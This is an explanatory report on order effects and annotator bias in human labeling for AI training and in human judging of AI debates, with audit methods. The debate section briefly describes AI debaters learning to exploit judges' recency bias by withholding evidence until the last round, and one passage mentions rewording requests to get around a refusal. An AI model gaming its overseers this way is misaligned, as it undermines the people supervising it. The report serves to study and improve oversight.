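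Developers can correct for flipped labels if they know the flip rate. In the example, (0.725 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) recovers the original 75%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that builds an equivalent correction into direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The guide suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to flip.

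Real flips occur mostly on close pairs, just as umpires' mistakes occurred mostly on ambiguous pitches. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates noise that mostly affects comparisons with small differences, and calls this more realistic than uniform noise. Such noise also does less harm. Suppose an annotator's lean towards one side raises her log-odds of choosing it by 0.27. At a true preference of 75%, this lean reverses 5% of her choices, the same share as before, but the recorded preference falls only to 74.7% and the reward gap shrinks by less than 2%. The lean changes only choices on which she was nearly indifferent, and those divide almost evenly between the two answers, so the reversals nearly cancel. The 12% figure therefore probably overstates the harm from a habit of alternating sides.

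The better answer can still get the higher reward when labels are much noisier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the noise in the Bradley-Terry model has the same effect as halving every reward gap. A pair that people would label correctly 90% of the time becomes one they label correctly 75% of the time. In a small simulated world, the paper's method did just as well with 10% more noise but worse with twice as much.

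Noise mainly increases the number of labels developers need. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons, of which 33.6% differed from what a noiseless judge would have chosen. The results still followed the learning trend that the paper's theory predicts, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes additional comparisons. Physicians' labels are expensive, so needing more of them may be a bigger problem for expert data than for crowd data.

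### When noise becomes a tilt

More labels don't help when label flips favor one kind of answer. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests its training method against random flips and against flips that depend on answer length. The length-dependent flips create a bias towards shorter answers, which a reward model can easily pick up because the length of an answer can be determined from its text.

An order effect likewise becomes a systematic bias when an item's place in the queue correlates with a feature of its text. Labeling teams can create such a correlation without noticing.

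Rating one answer at a time removes some of the protection that comparisons offer. If an annotator grows stricter over time, she marks down both answers in a pair, and her choice between them may not change. When she rates single answers, her strictness lowers the score directly. Random order still limits the harm. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* notes that it makes an annotator's drift raise or lower the rates for all groups of items alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than the rates themselves. A developer who uses a fixed cutoff, such as discarding every answer rated below 5, is still exposed to drift because the cutoff depends on those rates.

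Pass/fail safety labels have a further problem, because software can't shuffle "pass" and "fail" the way it shuffles left and right. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, and an otherwise perfect annotator tends slightly to alternate her labels, with a b1 of −0.02. By the reversal-rate formula, order flips 0.36% of her labels, half in each direction. Because unsafe answers are rarer, she fails only 0.2% of the safe answers but passes 1.8% of the unsafe ones. These wrong passes all come right after a rejection, and she passes 18% of the unsafe answers in that position. If the queue groups several versions of the same dangerous request together, unsafe answers will follow one another far more often. The reward model would then receive wrong passing labels concentrated on requests that someone has been rewording to get around a refusal.

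Contrast effects can bias a comparison between two chatbots. Suppose annotators rate single answers, and the software always shows the new model's answer right after the old model's. If the old model's answers are one standard deviation better than the average item, a contrast effect as large as the one among grant and consulting interviewers would lower the new model's ratings by about 0.1 standard deviations. Assimilation would raise them instead. Collecting ten times as many labels would reduce random error but leave the bias unchanged.

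When a queue is sorted from easy to hard, annotators reach the hard questions last. They may flag fewer problems as a session goes on, as mammogram readers did, so the hard questions would get fewer flags than if they had come first. Since a reward model can often recognize a hard question from its wording, it could learn to overrate answers to such questions.

Finally, as with the translation ratings, if all labelers see the items in the same order, that order can bias their labels on an item in the same direction. These errors may still average out across many unrelated items.

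### How experts label in practice

Demand for expert labels has grown quickly. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor, the AI training company he runs, has more than five million experts in its network. The figure comes from a funding announcement. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

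The same article reports advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Not all expert work pays this much. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, found in early December 2026 that median hourly rates ranged across platforms from $37 to $180 for medical and nursing roles and from $20 to $141 for law. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's website gave an average of $86 an hour in January.

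The work itself varies even more than the pay, as four projects show:

- For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on realistic professional tasks, experts in each occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them.
- *ProMedical* (2026) had ten licensed physicians compare pairs of medical answers and check them against detailed criteria.
- *LexPilot* (2026) hired two law graduates to decide whether requests for legal advice contained enough information.
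- *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (2026), a study of metaphor, used ordinary workers from Prolific and offers a comparison.

| Project | Who judged | Time per item | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Experts in the occupation | More than an hour | Not given |
| *ProMedical* | Physicians | About 30 minutes | $4 per item |
| *LexPilot* | Law graduates | About 68 seconds | $15 an hour |
| *Not all ANIMALs are equal* | Crowd workers | Up to 54 seconds | £12 an hour |

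The time per item matters because the influence of the previous item fades. Among grant interviewers, a gap of an hour or more roughly halved the contrast effect. *GDPval* graders start comparisons more than an hour apart, so one may have little effect on the next. The law graduates each completed 800 items in 15 hours, almost as fast as the crowd workers. Their expertise may have helped them, but the influence of each item had little time to fade before the next.

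Expert items also tend to be harder. *GDPval* graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The newer professional tasks in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) would take an expert a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for those in *GDPval*. Hard items can raise an expert's measured bias even if her knowledge would protect her on easier ones.

But expert work isn't always ambiguous. In *MKA* (2026), expert raters agreed 99.8% of the time because they judged objective criteria, such as whether a computed value fell within a set tolerance. The previous item can have little influence on a judgment like that.

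Many companies ask experts to grade with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Rubrics may protect experts less when quality is hard to define. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing lawyers assess legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two documents directly, their judgments matched the intended order 67% of the time. When they scored documents with rubrics, their judgments matched it 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and the scoring took more than twice as long. The intended order is an imperfect measure of quality, since it reflects how the researchers prompted the model. The result still suggests that developers should prefer comparisons for this kind of work, which would also let them randomize which document appears on each side.

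The number of labels per item also differs. Both law graduates reviewed every request in *LexPilot*, and *ProMedical* brought in a third, senior physician when the first two disagreed. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* collected four labels per item. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) collected five from trained annotators who were not subject experts. At least four of the five agreed on 45% to 90% of items, depending on the task. Two of its tasks used medical text but needed no medical training, because the guidelines specified which patterns to look for.

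Outsiders often can't tell how a team obtained its labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from research papers published between 2018 and 2025. Those papers frequently reported annotators' expertise and the number of items, but often left out annotators' training, their pay, how much they agreed and how the researchers settled disagreements.

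### Three crowd workers or one expert

A team with a fixed budget may have to choose between one expert label per item and several cheaper ones. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a project on false statements in medical text, general practitioners earned $130 an hour for settling the final labels, about seven times the lowest rate for first-pass annotators, which was just above $18.

Suppose order effects flip 2% of an expert's labels and 6% of each crowd worker's. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for preference labels. If three crowd workers label each item and their flips are independent, the majority is wrong when at least two of them flip the same label:

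3 × 0.06² × 0.94 + 0.06³ = 1.0%

The crowd does better than the expert, even though each worker is three times as biased. This advantage disappears if the workers flip the same labels.

| Who labels the item | Wrong labels caused by order |
|---|---|
| One expert | 2.0% |
| Three crowd workers, independent flips spread over all items | 1.0% |
| Three crowd workers, independent flips on the closest fifth of items | 4.3% |
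| Three crowd workers, identical flips | 6.0% |

The last row describes workers who see the items in the same order and react to it in the same way. Adding more workers with the same order-driven error would leave the figure at 6%. Even partial overlap is enough to cancel the crowd's advantage, because the majority is wrong about as often as the expert if all three workers share a little under a quarter of their flips.

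Giving each worker a separate random order prevents the shared error but not the problem in the third row. If all flips fall on the fifth of items whose two answers are closest in quality, each worker flips 30% of those items, and two of the three workers will often flip the same one by chance. These mistakes do less harm than a 4.3% error rate normally would, because the two answers are almost equally good.

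The comparison also leaves out knowledge, which is usually the reason for hiring an expert. Three laypeople who don't know that a dose is dangerous will approve it whatever order they see the items in. Order effects are a reason to collect a second or third expert label on important items, rather than to replace experts with a crowd.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Annotators can share a bias even if they never see the same queue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distressing working conditions change what annotators reward. They use "state" to mean an annotator's mood, attention and self-control while labeling. An annotator who has read about abuse and self-harm for hours might start to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately over answers that suggest professional help. This effect overlaps with session drift, but an annotator's state can also last for weeks or come from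 a different job.

Their basic formula mixes labels given in a normal state with labels given in a shifted one:

recorded preference = p0 + f × δ

Here p0 is the preference in a normal state, f is the share of labels that annotators give in the shifted state, and δ is how much that state changes the preference. If 20% of labels come from annotators whose preference for comforting answers has risen by 15 percentage points, the recorded preference rises by 3 points. Where annotators would normally have no preference, the data would show a 53% preference for comforting answers, and the reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.12 in their favor.

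Training the language model can magnify that gap. Developers usually penalize the model for moving far from its starting version, and the weaker the penalty, the more rewards affect its behavior. In the ideal case, an extra reward gap of Δr multiplies the odds of one answer relative to another by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. A gap of 0.12 raises the odds by 13% when λ = 1 and more than triples them when λ = 0.1. Real training may not reach this ideal, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

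Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish two ways annotators' states can vary. If they vary independently around a stable preference, the effects behave like noise and fade as labels accumulate. If distress pushes most affected annotators in the same direction, the average shifts by f × δ however many annotators there are, even if each person's state is independent of everyone else's.

Correlation between annotators doesn't change the average shift in this model, but it makes the data less informative than the number of annotators suggests. For groups of n annotators with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of annotators is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators are about as informative as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who label preferences.

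Small expert panels are vulnerable even when their members' judgments shift independently. If ten physicians contribute equally and one of them shifts by 15 points, the recorded preference moves by 1.5 points. The same shift by one person in a workforce of 1,000 would move it by 0.015 points.

A standard check on reward models would not detect a shared shift. Developers typically hold out some labels and test whether the reward model predicts them. If those labels come from the same annotators under the same conditions, a model that has learned the bias will score well.

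Besides missing viewing histories and break times, public datasets usually lack records of each annotator's workload, the support available and the other jobs a company assigned them, so researchers can't tell whether someone rating supportive chatbot answers in the afternoon had spent the morning labeling violent material.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, but do not report that rater state has affected any model. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with little from preference ranking. Their proposed pilot would compare three training stages of one openly available model on 200 prompts to check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. Even a positive result wouldn't show that annotators' distress caused the style. To show that, researchers would need annotators' rating histories, which companies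 keep private, or an experiment that varied working conditions.

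## Judging debates between AI systems

In an AI debate, the judge usually knows less about the question than the two systems arguing over it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created this gap with science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other a wrong one.

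A verdict can also serve as training data. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way to assign rewards in AI training. If the order of the arguments changes the verdict, it can change what the system learns.

A judge may lean towards whichever side spoke last in a debate (a recency effect). Her verdict in one debate may also influence her next one, as happens with asylum judges. Experience could reduce one of these effects without reducing the other.

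### Why the last argument can win

The standard explanation of recency is the belief-adjustment model of the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn. According to *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, the model holds that people start from their current opinion and adjust it after each new piece of information. The more strongly someone believes something, the more the same piece of contrary evidence lowers that belief. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) adds that favorable evidence raises a strong belief less than a weak one.

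In a simple version of the model, let S be the judge's belief that side A is right, from 0 to 1. An argument for A closes a share a of the distance to 1, and an argument for B removes a share b of the current belief:

belief after A speaks = S + a × (1 − S)

belief after B speaks = S − b × S

Suppose the judge starts with a 50% belief in A and both arguments have a strength of 0.5. If A speaks first, her belief in A rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%, so B wins by speaking last. If B speaks first, her belief in A falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%, so A wins by speaking last.

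The gap between the two results is a × b, or 25 percentage points here, whatever the judge believed at the start. A judge who followed Bayes' rule would show no gap, because each argument would shift the log-odds by the same amount in either order. Extra rounds widen the gap slightly, to 33 points after three rounds of equally strong arguments.

In this model, the order of the evidence makes no difference when all of it points the same way. Debates are vulnerable to order effects because their arguments conflict.

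Speaking last can also help for a better reason than recency bias, since the last speaker can answer everything the opponent has said. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four AI models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. The judge was an AI model, so the result may not apply to people. The study also can't separate recency from the advantage of replying, because swapping the order of the speeches would have put the replies before the arguments they answered.

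To isolate recency, researchers need simultaneous arguments, which they can show in either order.

### Auditors and tax professionals

Studies of auditors provide some of the most direct evidence on how experience affects recency. Auditors collect evidence piece by piece, for example on whether a company's internal controls would catch serious errors in its accounts. In the four experiments in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), auditors gave more weight to later evidence when the evidence was mixed, but order made no difference when it was all favorable or all unfavorable. The effect also depended on whether auditors revised their opinion after each item or gave a single judgment at the end.

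*Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* describes a similar experiment with 57 auditors. Each auditor read two favorable and two unfavorable pieces of evidence about a company's controls and updated their opinion after each one. Some saw the favorable evidence first and others saw it last. Their opinions again showed a recency effect.

Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that experience reduced recency in auditors' individual judgments. They found only weak evidence that experience also matters when an auditor reviews a subordinate's judgment that already contains a recency effect. Having senior experts check junior judges' verdicts on AI debates may therefore not remove the bias.

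Experience doesn't always eliminate recency, though. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found that the order of information still affected experienced tax professionals' opinions about ambiguous tax treatments. Training on the task may not eliminate it either. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), recency persisted after training designed partly to help participants understand the task, and it was larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence differed more in value, as the formula a × b implies.

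Experience could narrow the gap by making an auditor give each piece of evidence less weight. Under the formula, halving that weight shrinks the gap to a quarter of its size, from 25 points to about 6. But the auditor would also be slower to change her mind when the new evidence is good.

These studies are about professionals judging evidence in their own field, so they don't show how an auditor would compare with a layperson. The evidence also came from case materials, whereas an AI debater chooses its arguments to persuade the judge.

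### From one verdict to the next

Asylum hearings are the closest real-world comparison for how one debate verdict might influence the next. A government lawyer usually opposes the applicant, the hearing lasts for hours, and a professional decides. In the most comparable cases, judges were 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial, and this tendency to alternate was about two-thirds weaker among experienced judges than among others. If debate judges showed the same 3.3-point effect and each side won half the time, the order of debates would reverse about 1.7% of verdicts.

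AI debates differ from asylum hearings in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller:

- A grant of asylum means the same thing in every case, but "A wins" means little if software assigns the sides at random. A judge may still feel that B is due to win, just as people expect a run of heads to end.
- Asylum judges hear about two cases a day. A debate can take minutes, which leaves much less time for the influence of the last verdict to fade.
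- Asylum judges alternated more when consecutive applicants came from the same country. Consecutive debates may be about unrelated questions, which should weaken the effect, or all about one subject, which should strengthen it.
- An asylum judge may have to allow for a weak lawyer on one side. AI debaters can be two copies of the same model, which makes it easier to compare the arguments on their merits.

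Debate may be less vulnerable to the gambler's fallacy than *consultancy*, the usual alternative in these experiments. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is right half the time. A judge who has just met three honest consultants may expect the fourth to be dishonest. In a debate between a right and a wrong answer, one side always defends the right answer, so a judge never sees a run of honest or dishonest sessions.

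Earlier debates can also influence a judge for good reasons. Michael and colleagues point out that judges become more familiar with a topic as they judge more debates on it. If a judge learns from one debate that a certain study was fraudulent, she should use that knowledge in the next. So when researchers find that consecutive verdicts are related, they have to ask whether the judge carried over information or only a habit.

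### How the experiments handled order

Four experiments with human judges handled order differently. The table's session counts include consultancies for the first two experiments but only debates for Rahman and colleagues.

| Experiment | Human judges | Sessions per judge | Order within a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | 19 | About 22 on average | Simultaneous openings, then A before B |
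| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 21 | About 45 in the main test | Simultaneous |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | 51 | 8.8 debates on average | A, then B, then the judge |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 507 | 1 | Simultaneous, with the order swapped |

Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. The researchers assigned answers to the debaters at random, so speaking second did not favor the truth on average. But after the opening statements, debater B always spoke after debater A and just before the judge, which could still have affected individual verdicts.

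The judges also gave a probability after every round, like the auditors who updated their opinion after each piece of evidence. They could end the debate at any time, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. In 8% of the debates they got wrong, they changed their minds and stopped immediately, before either side could respond to their new reasoning. This hints at recency bias but doesn't measure it, because 8% is only about two debates out of 24 and the error analysis didn't cover debates in which a judge switched to the right answer at the last minute.

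The researchers told judges the right answer after each debate to help them improve. This feedback could build the skill that protects judges from order effects. It could also make them overreact to their last mistake, as when umpires shifted their calls after one was overturned.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories with AI debaters. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The judges answered 47 questions over four weeks, without feedback. With debate, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two possible answers.

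Khan and colleagues randomized the position of the answers. Position had little effect on human judges who read a debate, but a notably larger effect on people who saw no arguments. So people seem to rely on position mainly when they have little other evidence, just as umpires alternated their calls most on ambiguous pitches. This is encouraging for lay judges if the debate gives them useful evidence.

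Judges in this study also seem to have kept an open mind after the first round. None of the 16 who answered a survey said they usually decided after one round. Accuracy was the same whether judges read a finished debate or could comment between rounds, so taking part did not noticeably harm their judgment.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy lowered it from 61% to 60%.

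This experiment resembles asylum court more than the other experiments do. "True" and "false" meant the same thing in every debate, all the claims were about one subject, and each debate took about 11 minutes. The researchers balanced true and false claims across participants, so a judge who had called several claims true in a row might reasonably suspect that false ones were coming.

Some of debate's advantage could also come from practice or selection, because all 51 debate judges had already done the consultancy task and the researchers had chosen them for their thoughtful work on it. The judges' accuracy before each session was similar in the two phases, so selection for prior knowledge is unlikely to explain much of the advantage.

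The participants in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues were not experts in the scientific and technological topics, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. The design is clean, but each participant judged only one debate, so it can't show how someone judges her hundredth. That matters if developers employ people to judge debates full time.

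The main results of all four experiments concern accuracy and confidence, not how one verdict affects the next. Most of the experiments are also too small to detect an effect as large as the one in asylum courts. If each side wins half the time, the standard error of b1 is about 1/√n for n verdicts. To reach statistical significance, an effect would have to be about 9 percentage points in the 448 debates Rahman and colleagues collected, about 6 points in the 953 judgments from the main test by Khan and colleagues, and about 2.4 points in all 6,476 of their judgments, including those from training.

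Balancing the speaking order also doesn't stop AI systems from learning to exploit judges' biases, which Carro and colleagues warn may happen. If judges give too much weight to what they read last, a system trained to win debates could learn to save its best evidence for the final round, when its opponent can no longer reply. Critics of adversarial trials make a similar complaint about lawyers who keep evidence secret until the trial, which they call "trial by ambush". Having both sides argue simultaneously doesn't prevent them from holding back evidence if the number of rounds is fixed, because they know which round is last. If the judge decides when to stop, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a debater who holds back evidence risks never getting to use it.

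### Should the judge be an expert?

None of the four experiments compared subject experts with laypeople. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly competitive debaters, who were very experienced with arguments but did not know the stories. They recommend training future systems with skilled judges who are not experts in the subject.

One reason to prefer non-expert judges is that experts need the debate less. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chemist doesn't need two chatbots to debate whether a familiar reaction is dangerous, but she might need them for a new compound that they can assess more accurately than she can.

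Experts may also have stronger opinions before the debate starts. The belief-adjustment model can illustrate how this changes the order effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for a layperson the correct side's argument has a strength of 0.5 and the other side's has a strength of 0.4, and that an expert gives both arguments half as much weight.

| Judge | Belief in the right answer before the debate | After it, if the right side speaks last | After it, if the wrong side speaks last |
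|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson with no opinion | 50% | 65% | 45% |
| Expert with the right opinion | 80% | 73% | 68% |
| Expert with the wrong opinion | 20% | 37% | 32% |

The layperson's verdict depends on which debater speaks last. Neither expert's does, but the expert who starts with the wrong opinion gets the answer wrong in either order. Experts like these are only as accurate as their initial opinions, so they would have to be right 88% of the time before the debate to match the lay judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

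The order of arguments can sway even an expert with a strong opinion. If she starts out 90% sure of a claim and gives an argument for it and an argument against it a weight of 0.5 each, each argument moves her halfway toward certainty in its direction. She ends up 72.5% sure if the supporting argument comes last, but 47.5% sure if the opposing one does. Giving the arguments less weight reduces this effect but also makes her harder to correct.

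The experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that debate is less likely to correct confident judges. When judges started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with strong confidence, though the low-confidence figure comes from only about 26 debates. Strong confidence didn't help judges keep right answers either, since 13% of those with strong confidence switched to the wrong answer, compared with 12% of those with low confidence. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained more from debate, but the difference was only about four percentage points and could have been due to chance.

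Confidence seems to protect people from false arguments when they are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with an AI system that argued for either the true or the false answer. True and false arguments were equally persuasive to people with low confidence, but false arguments were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. However, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The system had no opponent in these conversations, so a debate might have helped people more.

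These findings concern confidence rather than expertise. A specialist whose confidence matches her knowledge should resist false arguments and order effects, but one who is equally confident outside her field would resist correction there. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats people's tendency to favor what they already believe as a general challenge for human oversight of AI.

The choice of judge therefore depends on how often experts' first opinions are right. When a question falls within an expert's knowledge, her opinion is valuable and the order of the arguments should matter little. A layperson may be easier to persuade of the truth on questions beyond the expert's knowledge, but the layperson's verdict is more likely to depend on who spoke last. Researchers could measure this trade-off by giving experts and laypeople the same simultaneous debates and reversing the order of the arguments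 for half of each group.

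## Reducing and detecting order bias in expert review

The easiest remedy for order bias is to shuffle the queue separately for each annotator, as Mathur and colleagues recommend. Annotators then no longer share order-driven errors, so the errors tend to cancel when their labels are averaged. Averaging n labels with independent errors divides the typical error by √n, so three experts reduce it by 42% and nine by two-thirds.

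Shuffling stops order effects from favoring one kind of answer across the whole dataset, but it doesn't make anyone less biased. If only one expert labels each item, as often happens when experts are scarce, every label still contains her full order effect. Mathur and colleagues draw the same distinction for machine translation. Average scores for whole translation systems should be fair in a large random sample, but scores for single translations remain biased, which matters if developers use them to train an automatic metric. A fixed order would also let someone deliberately raise or lower a system's score by always placing its output after a good or a bad one.

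### Matching remedies to causes

Other remedies act on the judge, and each addresses different causes.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Evidence | Cost when experts are few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed order for a second reader | Session drift | No gain in a large mammography trial | A second label on every item |
| Spacing out similar items | Contrast effects | A simulation of grant interviews | Someone must know which items are similar |
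| Breaks | Contrast effects and session drift | Both weakened after breaks in field data | Expert time |
| Pay for accuracy | Lack of attention to the current item | Worked for loan officers | Known answers for some items |
| Reference examples | A shifting standard | Indirect | Time to agree on the examples |
| Prompt feedback | Low precision | Mixed | Known answers, which value judgments lack |

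If two experts read a batch in opposite orders, averaging their scores can stop a steady drift in strictness from favoring early items. Suppose both experts become steadily stricter, by one point in total over 50 items. Each item's average score then falls by half a point, regardless of its position. The CO-OPS trial found no benefit from reversing the order, but its readers weren't becoming worse at finding cancer as they read. Reversal also doesn't remove the influence of neighboring items, since one reader sees item 20 just after item 19 and the other sees it just after item 21.

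Spacing out similar items can complicate an audit. If the software alternates between a topic the chatbot handles well and one it handles badly, an unbiased expert's labels will alternate too, so the regression has to control for topic.

Long breaks are expensive when an expert charges by the hour. Switching between two kinds of work may be a cheaper substitute, because asylum judges showed almost no tendency to alternate between granting and denying asylum when consecutive cases were of different types. Nobody seems to have tested this with annotators.

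Paying for accuracy nearly eliminated alternation among loan officers, but it doesn't always improve judgments. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) offered half of 2,784 crowd workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but accuracy didn't improve. The loan officers' pay depended on each decision, whereas most crowd workers could expect to miss the bonus however hard they tried.

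Reference examples may reduce order bias by giving a judge something fixed to compare each item with. The best reason to expect this is that good translation raters became less affected by the previous score as they went through a batch. If judges rate practice items first, the strongest bias might therefore occur before the real labels begin.

However, examples can also introduce bias. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, annotators marked uses of "rather than" that annoyed them. The instructions illustrated an annoying use with an invented sentence that rejected "inaccurate, unreliable" results, which nobody would want. The researchers acknowledge that this example may have drawn attention to the flaw they later studied. Giving each expert several varied examples in a different order would reduce that risk.

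Feedback on test items can teach an expert to judge more precisely, but the share of bad answers among those items can also shift her standard. A team should choose that share based on which kind of mistake is worse.

Warning people about order bias seems to do little. Briefing grant interviewers about contrast effects made no detectable difference, and neither did making philosophers reflect before they answered. Levari and colleagues found that warnings and incentives didn't stop people from broadening a concept as examples of it became rare.

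Teams can at least look for likely problems before collecting labels, using the 12 questions that Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) adapted from business psychology in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*. One is whether workers might rely too much on a particular reference point. In their example, a worker looking for paella pans may accept an ordinary saucepan if the items before it weren't kitchenware. They also reviewed three years of papers from a crowdsourcing conference and found that such biases could affect most of the studies, but that researchers rarely assessed or reported them.

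### How to audit a queue

An audit can show which order effects a team actually has. It requires some preparation before labeling starts:

1. Give each annotator a separate random order and save it.
2. Record who gave each label, its position in the queue, when the annotator opened and finished the item, and any later change to the label.
3. Show some items twice without telling the annotator.
4. Regress each label on the same annotator's previous label, controlling for the item's quality and the annotator's usual approval rate.
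5. Plot the approval rate against position, both within batches and across them.

Labels from other annotators who saw the items in different orders can measure each item's quality. If only one expert labels each item, random order still keeps clusters of good and bad items from biasing the estimate of b1, but the estimate is less precise. The approval rate should exclude the current label so that short sequences don't create false alternation.

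Researchers can also use the timestamps to test whether the previous item's influence on the current rating is weaker after a long pause, as it should be if the influence is real. They can also rerun the regression with the next item's quality in place of the previous item's. An annotator who hasn't yet seen the next item can't react to it, so a clear "effect" would mean that the order wasn't random or that the regression is faulty.

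Hidden repeats show how consistently an annotator applies her standard and whether it shifts between the two showings, which b1 does not measure. They can also test for sequential bias if the software shows each repeated item once after a good item and once after a bad one.

Eighty repeats are too few for that test. Suppose an expert changes her label on 20 of the 80 items, and she is ten percentage points more likely to approve an item after a bad one than after a good one. In about 14 of the 20 changes, she should approve the item after the bad one and reject it after the good one, and in the other 6 she should do the reverse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

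### How many decisions an audit needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). With a standard error of roughly 1/√n, this gives:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / b1² ≈ 7.85 / b1²

The table shows how much labeling time that would take at the speeds of two expert projects, *LexPilot* (68 seconds per item) and *ProMedical* (30 minutes per item).

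| True b1 | Decisions needed | Hours at 68 seconds each | Hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | about 780 | 15 | 390 |
| −0.05 | about 3,100 | 59 | 1,570 |
| −0.03 | about 8,700 | 165 | 4,360 |

A good measure of quality helps. If it explains half the variation in the labels, half as many decisions are enough.

A small panel can't rule out a small bias. Ten physicians who label 100 items each provide 1,000 decisions. Even if the estimate of b1 is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to +0.06. At an approval rate of 50%, a b1 of −0.06 reverses 3% of labels, so a team that finds no significant order effect may still have one large enough to matter.

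Comparing experts with laypeople takes even more data, because both estimates are uncertain. A team would need about 6,300 decisions from each group to distinguish a b1 of −0.05 for experts from −0.10 for crowd workers. This may be one reason nobody has published such a comparison for preference labels.

### A worked audit of two experts

The October 2026 study of "rather than" shows how a very small panel can be audited. Two of its authors, both experienced researchers in language processing, labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase in two batches. They didn't know which papers the sentences came from, and each saw them in a separate random order. In each batch, the software repeated 40 early items later under new identifiers, giving each annotator 80 hidden repeats in total.

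The first annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of the 80 repeats, and the second on 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away, so the repeats show no clear drift. Of the 138 uses that annoyed at least one annotator, only 19 annoyed both. Each annotator was much more consistent than that on the repeats, so they probably disagreed because they had different tastes.

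The study's largest shift was the second annotator's rise from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches on 2026 papers. The repeated items could not have revealed this shift because each was shown twice within the same batch. Showing 40 items from the first batch again in the second would have tested directly whether the annotator's standard had changed.

Even this jump could be luck. Annoying uses rose from about 14 out of 252 in the first batch to about 40 out of 400 in the second, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. If the jump is real, a different day or mood could explain it, and so could the researchers' earlier analysis of the first batch. The mix of items is a less likely cause, because the second batch had a larger share of 2026 papers, which contained nearly all the annoying uses, and people usually apply a concept more narrowly when examples become common.

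The annotators' impressions were unreliable. The first annotator felt that the phrase became more annoying as the work went on, but this annotator's rate rose from 6% to 11% after the first fifth of the queue and then stayed roughly flat.

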